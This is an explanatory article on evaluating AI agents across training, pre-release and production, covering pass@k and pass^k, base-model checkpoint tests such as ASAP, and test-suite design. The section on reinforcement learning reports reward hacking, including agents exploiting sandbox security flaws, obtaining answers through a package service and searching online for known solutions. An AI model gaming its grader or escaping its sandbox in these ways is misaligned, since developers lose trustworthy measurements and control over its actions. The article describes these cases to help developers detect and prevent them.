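# Staged evaluation of AI agents: capability checks in training, trust and usefulness studies before release, and monitoring in production

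## The three stages and the question each one answers

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also search a database, change a booking or send a payment, and each step depends on what the previous one returned. Evaluating an agent means giving it work under known conditions and measuring how well it does, usually to inform a decision, such as whether to continue a training run or let customers use the agent.

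The three stages inform different decisions, which depend on different facts. While a model is in training, its developers want to know what it can do. Before they release an agent built on it, they need to know whether people can rely on the agent and benefit from it. Once the agent is in production, used daily by real customers, the question is how it affects them and the systems it can reach. A team can answer one of these questions well and still know little about the next.

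### The parts of a test

The usual vocabulary follows *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, evaluators run several trials of each task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and replies. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, scores the trial. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that passes inputs to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A score always reflects the model and harness together, so the same model can score differently with a different harness. Most agent tests run in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment where the agent's actions have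 no effect on anything outside it.

The remaining term, outcome, means the state the agent leaves behind. For example, a customer asks for a seat to Lisbon on Friday, and the transcript ends with the agent assuring her that she has one. The outcome is what the airline's reservation database then contains. The booking tool may have returned an error that the agent ignored, or the database may show a reservation for Saturday, or two reservations. A grader that reads only the closing message would pass the agent in all of these cases.

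In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox called Thinkingbox with 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. They graded each trial mainly on the records the agent left behind. Averaged across models, about 80% of failures came from tool errors, failed lookups or unmet preconditions from which the agent did not recover, and in some of these the agent continued as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the tool call succeeded but the resulting record was wrong, and the agent sometimes reported success.

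Checking the outcome does not catch everything either. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested airline and retail agents by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct final state, and by checking that the replies contained the facts the customer needed. They pointed out that an agent could get full marks and still break the rules, for instance by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent. The database is the same with or without that consent, so the violation is visible only in the transcript.

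An imaginary agent that handles refunds for an online shop illustrates these distinctions. It has 50,000 customer conversations a week and can access the shop's orders and payments. A written policy sets out which refunds it may grant, and it can pass difficult cases to the shop's staff. When the agent writes that a refund is on its way, that sentence is part of the transcript, while the outcome is the entry in the payment system, with its amount and recipient.

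### Set tasks and real use

Intrinsic evaluation means testing a system on set tasks, apart from the people and setting it is meant to serve. Its opposite is evaluation in use, where the system works among those people and the evaluator observes what happens to them and their work. The imaginary refund agent might complete every set task in a sandbox and still do badly in use, because customers with valid claims find the conversation tiresome and give up halfway.

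The distinction is much older than language-model agents. In *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) developed a framework for testing all kinds of language software. Sparck Jones summarised it in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, where she used the word "setup" for a computer system plus the people involved with it. She warned that evaluators easily pay too much attention to the system and too little to its surroundings. Her example was an imagined program that teaches architecture students to design houses. An evaluation could cover only the part that interprets typed questions, or it could cover the program together with its students and measure whether they grasp planning concepts quickly. These evaluations need different data and measures, and she concluded that there is no single correct way to evaluate such a system.

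*Evaluation of NLP Systems* (Resnik and Lin, 2010) describes a rough progression of evaluation methods, using the example of a search engine with a component that analyses sentences. First, the evaluator can compare the component's output with an answer key. The second step is an extrinsic evaluation, which measures whether the component improves the search results. Third, real users can look up answers to fixed questions in a laboratory, where the evaluator also records how long they take and how satisfied they are. The last step is deployment. Each step brings the test closer to what the developer cares about, but in deployment the evaluator loses experimental control and the chance to repeat the test exactly.

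The earlier stages of evaluation require fewer resources, so people are tempted to stop there. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reports that researchers often substitute intrinsic tests for extrinsic ones, although the two may not correlate for several kinds of language software, including text generation. This substitution is riskier with agents because they take actions. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe a shift from asking whether one output is correct to asking whether a system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints.

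### What changes from stage to stage

The table sets the three stages side by side. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training.

| Stage | Thing tested | Question | Typical metrics | Who or what judges | Decision | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A checkpoint in a simple harness | What can the model do? | pass@1 and pass@k on set tasks | Answer keys and code | Continue, change or stop the training run | Wasted computing, or an ability that nobody noticed |
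| Before release | The assembled agent, in a sandbox and then with trial users | Can people rely on it and gain from it? | pass^k; how closely users' trust follows the agent's correctness; time saved and quality of work | Code, model graders, trained raters, study participants | Release, repair or hold back | A faulty agent reaches customers, or a useful one does not |
| Production | The live agent with its users, tools and data | What does it do to real users and systems? | Rates of wrong actions, complaints and hand-overs to staff | Customers, staff who read transcripts, automatic checks | Widen access, narrow it or roll back | Customers lose money and real records go wrong |

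A metric that works at one stage can mislead at another, most obviously because the thing being tested has changed. A checkpoint's score on arithmetic problems is weak evidence of how an agent will perform with a refund policy, a payment tool and a spending limit, any of which can cause or prevent a failure. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) therefore treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, including its prompts, tools and guardrails, rather than of the model alone.

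The mix of work also changes. Qi and colleagues define an agent's trustworthiness as an average over the situations it will meet in deployment. A benchmark averages over a different set of situations, so the two figures agree only if the sets are alike. Suppose the imaginary refund agent succeeds on 95% of plain returns and 60% of disputed charges. It scores 77.5% on a test suite with equal numbers of each. If nine in ten live conversations are plain returns, it succeeds on 91.5% of conversations and fails 4,250 times a week. If the shop then ships a faulty batch and disputes rise to half of all conversations, failures rise to 11,250 a week, even though the agent hasn't changed.

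Unlike sandbox tasks, live conversations have no correct final state defined in advance. Anthropic lists this missing ground truth among the drawbacks of production monitoring, along with problems reaching users before the team hears of them. Each live conversation also happens only once, so a team cannot rerun it to see how often the agent would get it right. The two metrics that follow both depend on such repetition.

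### pass@k and pass^k

Let p be the agent's chance of success on one trial of a given task, and suppose that the trials are independent. Then for k trials:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k (read "pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. When k = 1, both equal the agent's success rate on a single trial. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, except on tasks where the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98%, because the chance that all three trials fail is 1 in 64. Its pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

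Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate both quantities from a limited number of trials. If n trials of a task gave c successes, and C(a, b) stands for the number of ways of choosing b things from a, the standard estimates are:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The second formula estimates pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. If an agent succeeds in three trials out of four, only one of the four possible groups of three contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%. Cubing the observed rate of 75% would give 42%, but that method is biased upward. For an agent whose true success rate is 75%, the true pass^3 is 42%, while cubing the observed rate from four trials gives about 52% on average. Counting groups gives 42% on average, though any single estimate from four trials is still very rough.

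A worse error is to average success rates across tasks first. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% of the time on another. The mean is 70%, and 0.7 cubed is about 34%. But the agent's pass^3 is 0.9 cubed, or 72.9%, on the first task and 0.5 cubed, or 12.5%, on the second, and the mean of those is about 43%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the calculation has to be done for each task before averaging. Reversing the order understates pass^k and overstates pass@k. For the same two tasks, the correct pass@3 is about 94%, but the shortcut gives 97%.

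The discrepancy can be enormous on real data. Li and colleagues ran 20 trials of every Thinkingbox task. Claude Opus 5, the best of their models on first attempts, succeeded in 66.5% of trials. Raising 0.665 to the twentieth power gives about 0.03%, which would mean the agent could do almost nothing dependably. But the measured pass^20 was 47.5%. Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks in all 20 trials, and its failures were concentrated in the other tasks. This is far more useful to know than the average, because a company could give the agent the kinds of work it does dependably and keep the rest for its staff.

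The same data show how much a ranking depends on the metric:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 trails Opus 5 by nine points on single attempts and by thirty when all twenty attempts must succeed. Qwen3.8-27B scores very poorly in the last column, but it solved 89.4% of tasks at least once in twenty attempts (pass@20).

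### Which one fits which stage

The history of the two metrics explains much of how they are used. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They could count a problem as solved if any sample worked because they had unit tests, small programs that check whether code does what it should, to identify a working sample. They describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests.

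Customer service has no such oracle to discard the imaginary refund agent's wrong attempts and keep a better one. If the agent's first attempt sends money to a stranger, a second attempt that pays the right customer does not bring that money back. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this kind of work, where the agent has to handle the same request correctly however the customer phrases it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, but still be unacceptable when it acts alone.

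Before release, a team needs to know both pass@1 and pass^k. Each customer usually makes a request once, which is why Milletarì and Kundu call pass@1 a central measure of practical performance. It determines how many customers are disappointed. If the imaginary refund agent succeeds in 99% of live conversations, it fails 500 times a week, whatever its pass^k. The team can use pass^k to see whether those failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request or spread across many. If pass^k is low but the average is decent, success depends on luck across many kinds of request, so the shop cannot solve the problem by routing a few difficult kinds to its staff.

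During training, pass@k matters more, because frequent failure is not yet a problem. If a half-trained model succeeds once in twenty trials, it can already produce the right behaviour, and further training may make that behaviour more frequent. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful trials. The mean pass rate rose in all five business areas, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. Pass@5 showed no statistically significant change and pass@20 barely changed, while the estimates of pass^k rose. Training had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, and had added few new ones. A developer looking only at pass@20 would have missed this improvement, and one looking only at the mean might have mistaken it for new abilities. Pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model, and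 Milletarì and Kundu caution that it neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after more training.

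## Checking capability while the model is being trained

Developers train a language model in phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Many developers then add a phase called mid-training or continued pretraining, which uses more selective data that may include transcripts of agents at work. The last phase, post-training, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked examples, and goes on to reinforcement learning.

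Developers save checkpoints during training and test them to settle the mixture of training data, to choose which checkpoint to continue from, and to decide when continuing a phase is no longer worthwhile. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing a model's core abilities after pretraining is very expensive and often works badly. Developers therefore want to know during pretraining whether a model will make a good agent, even though it cannot yet act as one.

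### Why ordinary tests fail on a base model

Most of the work on this problem uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of the bug, and the project's own tests show whether its changes fix it. The agent works through a harness, which gives it instructions, a list of tools and a strict format for calling them. A base model may write more instructions, as if continuing a manual, or write a tool call that the harness cannot read. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models score near zero on such benchmarks, even with many attempts per task, because they cannot operate the harness. Two checkpoints that both score zero may still differ greatly in how capable they could become with further training.

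Older benchmarks of short, self-contained problems can be run on base models, but many predict agent performance poorly. Yu and colleagues compared ten base models' scores on such benchmarks with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished models built on them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval, a popular set of small programming problems, and 0.83 for RepoBench, the best of these benchmarks. Qin and colleagues found six models that scored within two points of one another on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but whose finished versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

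### Likelihood, static questions and prediction

The cheapest alternative needs no output from the model. The evaluator takes a text that a competent programmer or agent wrote and computes the probability that the checkpoint assigns to it. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token, given everything before it)

The sum runs over the tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and B is the length of the text in bytes. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently. Small differences in the score add up over a whole action. Two of the base models that Yu and colleagues tested scored 0.149 and 0.092 on the same kind of agent action. For an action of 400 bytes, that comes to about 60 bits for the first model and 37 for the second, so the second is about seven million times more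 likely to write exactly that action.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, used likelihood to help choose the base model for its coding agent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) explains that the company computed the likelihood of its own private code, which could not have leaked into anyone's training data, under three candidate models. It also tested how well the candidates knew software libraries and kept track of a file through many edits. The team left out agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning changes agent abilities so much that early scores had predicted little. DeepSeek V3.2 had the best likelihood and the best file tracking, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which knew the most about libraries and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

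The team also checked whether likelihood predicts later success. It gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same brief fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with better likelihood earned more reward. Three versions of one model can suggest the direction of this relationship, but they are too few to predict how much a given improvement in likelihood will raise reward.

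Developers score their models on different kinds of text. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek (2026) scored its base models on internal documents, code and academic material. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes scoring checkpoints during pretraining and mid-training, using held-out agent transcripts alongside tests of single abilities.

Transcripts are closer to an agent's work, but many of their steps are routine, and a high probability on those steps mostly reflects imitation of whichever model wrote them. Yu and colleagues therefore replayed successful transcripts and ran the project's tests after every code change to find the first step at which the tests passed. Scoring only this step raised the rank correlation with finished models' scores from 0.915 to 0.964. Among ten models, swapping three pairs of neighbours in a perfect ranking gives a correlation of 0.964.

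Another weakness of likelihood is that one wrong character can ruin a fix while barely changing its probability. Yu and colleagues added two tests at the same decisive step. In one, the checkpoint picks the working action from four options, three of which had failed the project's tests. In the other, it writes its own continuation, which is then run against the project's tests. The correlations were 0.867 and 0.951, respectively. These figures come from ten models of very different strength, whereas checkpoints from a single training run differ much less. Yu and colleagues also gave three base models identical fine-tuning, and all three tests, including likelihood, ranked them correctly. However, a random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six, and agreement was weaker for some tests when the transcripts came from other sources.

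APTBench turns successful transcripts into static questions. In one type, the model reads a bug report and the first steps of a repair, then picks the next plan from several options. The wrong options come from later in the same transcript. In another type, the model must write the next command, and only an exact match counts. Most questions follow three worked examples that show the answer format. Qin and colleagues found that the scores tracked finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified much better than general benchmarks did. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes using APTBench to evaluate a small base model during its training on agent data.

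The questions have faults, however. On one of the command-writing tasks, the large GLM-4.5 scored zero and its smaller version scored 27%. This result pulled the large model's average on software questions below the smaller model's. Yu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, used automated review to audit 1,682 of the questions and judged 43.2% invalid because the marked answer was wrong or another option was also right. Total scores may still track agent ability despite such errors, but an evaluator cannot treat them as the share of decisions a model gets right.

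*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's agent benchmark scores from its results on ordinary benchmark items. It used the results of 14 finished models on 19 ordinary benchmarks and four agent benchmarks to select the 100 ordinary items that best predicted each agent score. When each model was left out in turn and its score predicted from the others, the average error was 3.8 percentage points, at less than 1% of the cost of a full agent evaluation. On SWE-bench Verified the error was 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was only 0.67. Even small errors can put models in the wrong order when their true scores are close, as they usually are for neighbouring checkpoints.

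Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor training, but they warn that its errors may grow when a new model is unlike those it was calibrated on. A base checkpoint is very different from a finished model. SWE-bench Verified involves no images, but many of the items chosen for it test visual puzzles or information retrieval, because most of the 14 models already handled the coding items. A team that used this score to choose its data mixture could raise the score by adding visual puzzles, without improving the model's programming.

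Another option is to give every checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning and then run an ordinary agent benchmark. This solves the harness problem, but the result reflects both the checkpoint and the fine-tuning. A checkpoint that lacked a skill may learn it from the fine-tuning examples, which shrinks the difference between checkpoints that the developer wanted to measure.

| Method | Work for each checkpoint | Main weakness |
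|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of reference text | One reading of the text, with nothing generated | Rewards resemblance to the reference |
| Static questions from transcripts | About 6,000 short answers, many after prompts of over 16,000 tokens | The model never faces the results of its own actions |
| Prediction from selected items | 100 short answers, once the calibration models have full agent scores | Calibrated on finished models |
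| Brief fine-tuning, then an agent benchmark | A training run, for instance on 70,000 examples, and then hundreds of agent trials | Changes the model under test |
| Running the base model as an agent | Up to 30 model calls per trial and thousands of trials | Depends on the format and on help at the start |

### ASAP: running the base model as an agent

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as APTBench, introduces the last of these methods, Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP). ASAP changes the harness without changing the model's weights, so that a task looks like a document for the model to continue.

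The document resembles a technical log. Each step has a heading, free text in which the model reasons, and a command between two tags. When the model writes the closing tag, the harness pauses the model, runs the command and adds the output between another pair of tags. The model then continues. In a trial on 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% with this format and 4% when the whole log had to be in JSON, a strict data format.

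The harness starts the log for each task with the first three steps of a transcript by a finished model, which show how the work proceeds and may open some relevant files. All models get the same three steps for a given task. The researchers checked that these steps did not reveal the solution, and they stopped at three because longer openings sometimes contained part of the fix. Without these steps, Qwen3.5-35B solved 24% of the 100 tasks and MiMo-V2.5 solved 28%. With them, the scores rose to 33% and 42%. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap grew from 4 to 9 points, so the size of the gap depends partly on how much help the models get. Using openings written by another model changed the scores by at most three points.

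The harness also gives one hint for each of two common failures. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, the harness rejects the submission with a message that at least one file needs a change. A second empty submission ends the trial. If the model keeps issuing the same command, the harness blocks it and suggests a different approach, and it ends the trial if the model gets stuck that way again. The hints contain nothing specific to the task. A trial also ends after 30 steps, and the project's tests then grade whatever the model has changed.

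Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times on each of the 500 tasks. The first three columns of results come from the SWE-agent harness, and the last column comes from the OpenHands harness.

| Base model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Tasks solved in all eight runs | pass@1 with OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 59.40% | 82 | 37.52% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23% | 56.20% | 67 | 39.23% |
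| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 46.60% | 16 | 32.95% |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 41.40% | 4 | 19.73% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.38% | 24.20% | 0 | 4.00% |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.12% | 23.00% | 0 | 4.67% |

Qwen3-30B solved 121 of the tasks (24%) in at least one of eight runs, but it solved none in all eight. The model would therefore have successful runs to learn from in reinforcement learning on those 121 tasks, but it cannot yet do any of them reliably.

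When the harness is switched to OpenHands, Qwen3.5-9B gains 11 points, Qwen3-30B loses three, and the two strongest models swap ranks. A developer who changes the harness halfway through a training run can't compare the earlier checkpoints with the later ones.

Qin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned four of the models on the same 70,000 examples and ran them in the normal harness. The ranking did not change, but the gap between Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B shrank from 27 points to 18, as one would expect if fine-tuning supplies some of what the weaker model lacked. The matching rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because two of the four models were within a point of each other both times. Qin and colleagues treat the result only as a consistency check and do not argue that ASAP predicts how good a finished model will be.

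### Nine checkpoints of one model

The researchers then applied ASAP to nine checkpoints of their own model, which they had trained in five stages. Stage 1 was general pretraining, and the table gives the scores from stage 2 on. The midpoint checkpoints come from two thirds of the way through a stage. Context length is the amount of text the model handles at once in training.

| Stage | New in this stage | Context length (tokens) | pass@1 at midpoint | pass@1 at end |
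|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Higher-quality data, with questions and instructions | 8,000 | 9.42% | 10.15% |
| 3 | Agent transcripts and longer context | 32,000 | 22.95% | 27.30% |
| 4 | Longer context | 128,000 | 28.85% | 29.95% |
| 5 | Longer context | 256,000 | not tested | 30.65% |

In the last third of stage 3, the average on conventional benchmarks changed by only 0.09 points, while the ASAP score rose by 4.35. A team that watched only the conventional average would have had little reason to continue training.

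The rise from 10.15% to 27.30% in stage 3 is far too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Stage 3 introduced agent transcripts and a longer context at the same time, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. An agent's log easily exceeds 8,000 tokens, and they had to extend the stage 2 model's context beyond its training length to test it on such logs. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from being able to read the whole log.

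The transcripts show that by the end of stage 2 the model already wrote valid tool calls 97% of the time, so it had little left to learn about the format. In stage 3, the share of trials that ended with a usable code change rose from 36% to 64%, and the model repeated itself less. The transcripts don't show what caused these improvements. Training on transcripts could have, and so could a longer context, since a model that loses track of its earlier steps is likely to repeat them.

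To separate the two causes, a developer would train two more versions from the end of stage 2, one with longer documents but no transcripts and the other with transcripts cut to 8,000 tokens. Good transcripts are scarce and long-context training is expensive, so a team with a limited budget needs to know which one to pay for.

### How large a difference has to be

Stage 5 raised the score from 29.95% to 30.65%. Whether this 0.7-point gain means anything depends on the noise in the test. If a checkpoint succeeds on a share p of tasks and the evaluator tries n tasks once each, the standard error of the score is:

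√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/500) ≈ 0.02, or 2 points

A score of 30% could easily have been 28% or 32% with different tasks and different luck. When two such scores come from separate sets of tasks, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.9 points, four times the gain in question.

Qin and colleagues did better than that by running every checkpoint eight times on the same 500 tasks. Repeated runs reduce the noise from luck in a single attempt, but not the noise from the choice of tasks, since an unusually easy task is easy on every attempt. Comparing two checkpoints on the same tasks removes most of that second kind of noise, because an easy task helps both.

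The published results allow an estimate of what remains. On a task with success chance p, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p). This is also the chance that a first attempt fails and a second succeeds, which is exactly what pass@2 adds to pass@1. The average variance from luck is therefore pass@2 minus pass@1. For each of the three strongest base models in SWE-agent it is about 0.087, and it is probably similar for checkpoints that score 30%. If two checkpoints are equally good on every task, the standard error of the difference between them is then:

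| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Different sets of 500 tasks, one attempt each | 2.9 points |
| The same 500 tasks, one attempt each | 1.9 points |
| The same 500 tasks, eight attempts each | 0.7 points |

The gain in stage 5 is about one standard error, so it is not good evidence that the model improved on these tasks. For a difference of 0.7 points to reach two standard errors, each checkpoint would need about 28 attempts per task, or 14,000 trials. The gain of 2.65 points from the end of stage 3 to the end of stage 4 is four standard errors and probably real. Qin and colleagues write that ASAP consistently separates the midpoint of a stage from its end, but that is too strong for stages 2 and 4, where the gains from midpoint to end (0.73 and 1.10 points) are both below two standard errors.

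Picking the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also biases the reported score upward. With eight runs on fixed tasks, a single checkpoint's score varies by about half a point by chance. Among nine equally good checkpoints, the highest score would on average be 0.7 points above the true value, as much as the gain from stage 5. A developer can remove this bias by running the chosen checkpoint again and reporting only the new runs.

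Repeating the evaluation cannot measure how much results vary between training runs. If a developer trains one model on each of two data mixtures and the results differ by two points, part of the difference may come from the random order of the data. The developer would need more training runs to find out how much. A flat score also does not prove that stage 5 was wasted, because the stage was meant to extend the context to 256,000 tokens, and bug fixes of at most 30 steps may rarely need that much. Before cutting such a stage, a team should test the checkpoint on tasks that need the longer context.

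### Reward and held-out tests in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model can now use a harness, so ordinary agent benchmarks work. Training also produces its own score, the average reward, without a separate evaluation, and a rising reward curve looks much like growing capability.

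Training reward is a poor substitute for an evaluation, partly because the conditions keep changing. Cursor's team never trained on the same prompt twice, so the model could not memorise answers through repetition. But the team gave it harder tasks as training went on, which lowers the average reward for a model of the same ability. The reward also included penalties for length and bonuses for coding style and communication, so the total could rise because the agent's outputs got shorter. At DeepSeek, short attempts finished first and dominated the early batches unless the developers corrected for this.

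A held-out set is a fixed set of tasks that developers never train on, so that scores from different dates are comparable. Cursor's team ran selected checkpoints on such tasks in a frozen copy of its production system, with the tools customers would have. During training, both the average score and the best score from several attempts improved, whereas the best score had barely changed in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison.

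How closely the held-out tasks resemble the training tasks also matters. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the finished Composer 2 scored 61.3% and its base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, they scored 73.7% and 65.1% in Cursor's harness, though Kimi's developers report 73.0% for K2.5. Composer 2 had trained in Cursor's harness on work like that in CursorBench, so its 25-point gain there is good evidence of improvement within Cursor's product but much weaker evidence of improvement at programming elsewhere.

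Held-out environments are a stricter test than held-out tasks, because the tools, data and rules are new as well. For the imaginary refund agent, held-out tasks would be new customers at the same shop, while a held-out environment would be another shop with different payment tools and a different refund policy. An agent that had memorized the first shop's rules instead of learning to read the policy would do well with the new customers but badly in the new shop. DeepSeek tracked its model's score on a separate coding benchmark in several harnesses during training, but it had trained the model in those same harnesses, so the curves cannot show how well the model would perform in an unfamiliar one.

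Reward can also rise because the model has learned to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose that the grader for the imaginary refund agent checks only whether the customer received the requested amount. During training, the share of trials that earn the reward rises from 70% to 82%, but the share in which the agent pays a refund that the policy forbids rises from 3% to 20%. Developers watching the reward curve would see an improvement even though correct handling fell from 67% to 62%.

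DeepSeek reports that its agents often tried this in training. Some exploited known security flaws in the sandbox, and others obtained answers through the service that supplies software packages. The developers restricted each sandbox's permissions and network access and counted a crashed environment as a failed attempt. They also re-audit a task whenever they use it in a new training run, because the new transcripts may reveal a fault that earlier models had not found. Cursor's team saw milder side effects, such as long passages of reasoning left in code comments, and added rewards to correct them.

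A held-out set protects against this only if it doesn't have the same weakness. DeepSeek cut off internet access, removed the projects' edit histories and cleared stored files before its final coding tests, and still saw agents looking for ways around the tasks. It helps to grade held-out trials by a different method from the one used in training, such as checking whether a refund followed policy as well as whether it was paid. It also helps to read transcripts of the trials that earned the highest reward.

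A clean result on the base model also doesn't carry over to later checkpoints. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 base-model transcripts for attempts to look up a known solution online and found 17. Training had never rewarded those models for finding a shortcut, so developers have to repeat the search on checkpoints from reinforcement learning.

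## Building the test suite for the assembled agent

After a model finishes training, a team puts it in the harness customers will use, with its tools, written policy and spending limits. From then on, the team tests the model and harness together.

CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Its developers had run every model in their own harness, CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% in CORE-Agent on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. Someone choosing between the two models would therefore have picked Opus 4.1 after testing in CORE-Agent and Opus 4.5 after testing in Claude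 Code. The developers do not know why, but they suggest that Anthropic may have tuned Opus 4.5 to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have held a stronger model back.

Most harness effects are smaller, and chance explains part of them. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on programming tasks and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed the same share. On a larger set, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The larger differences depended on the model. The OpenCode harness was 8 to 9 points behind the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points ahead of one of them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A vendor's own harness does not always help either. In *Measuring time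 horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR compared Claude Code with its own simpler harnesses and found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code.

Harnesses can also affect how well an agent follows rules. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models on the same 156 cases at a simulated bank in each of five harnesses. One model handled between 82.1% and 93.6% of cases correctly, depending on the harness, while another's results stayed within two points. The first model did worst when it had to search for the bank's policy instead of having the full text in its instructions. The difference in sensitivity between models fell just short of statistical significance. Even so, a team that moves the imaginary refund agent's policy into a search tool should rerun the whole suite.

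### Writing the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in bug reports, support requests and the checks it already makes by hand. For the imaginary refund agent, these might include a double payment and a refund sent to the wrong card. A small suite is enough at first, when most changes to the agent have large effects, but it will miss small ones. Liu and Han estimate that 45 tasks reveal a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks reveal a difference of 5 points 80% of the time.

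Each task should be clear enough that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. Suppose the shop accepts returns "within 30 days", and a customer writes 32 days after ordering and 28 days after delivery. One expert counts from the order and the other from the delivery, so the task would only measure which reading the agent chose. The shop has to settle its policy before anyone can write the test. The agent also needs access to every requirement that the grader enforces. Anthropic describes tasks at METR in which agents were told to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

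The next step is to create a reference solution, a series of tool calls and replies that passes every grader. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer. In Anthropic's experience, a task that a strong agent fails in all of 100 trials is usually broken.

The suite also needs cases in which the agent should not act, or the team may end up with an agent that approves every payment. Pairs of cases on either side of a rule's limit are especially informative. Huyut tested a 14-day right of withdrawal with credit agreements signed 5, 13, 14, 15 and 30 days earlier, and gave the agents calendar dates so that they had to count the days. With an ordinary tool-calling harness, the agents handled only 67% of the withdrawal cases correctly, though they scored at or near 100% on most other rules. An earlier pilot had hidden this weakness. It used a shorter policy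 and supplied the day counts, and every harness scored 97% or more.

Test cases in which the agent should refuse a request can reward an agent for doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned only empty replies on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, more than a GPT-4o agent did. Many of the tasks contain a request that the agent should refuse, and the empty replies passed because they left the database unchanged. A team can catch this problem by running a do-nothing agent through its own suite. The team should also report forbidden actions and wrongful refusals separately, as Huyut did, because a single success rate can stay the same while one falls and the other rises.

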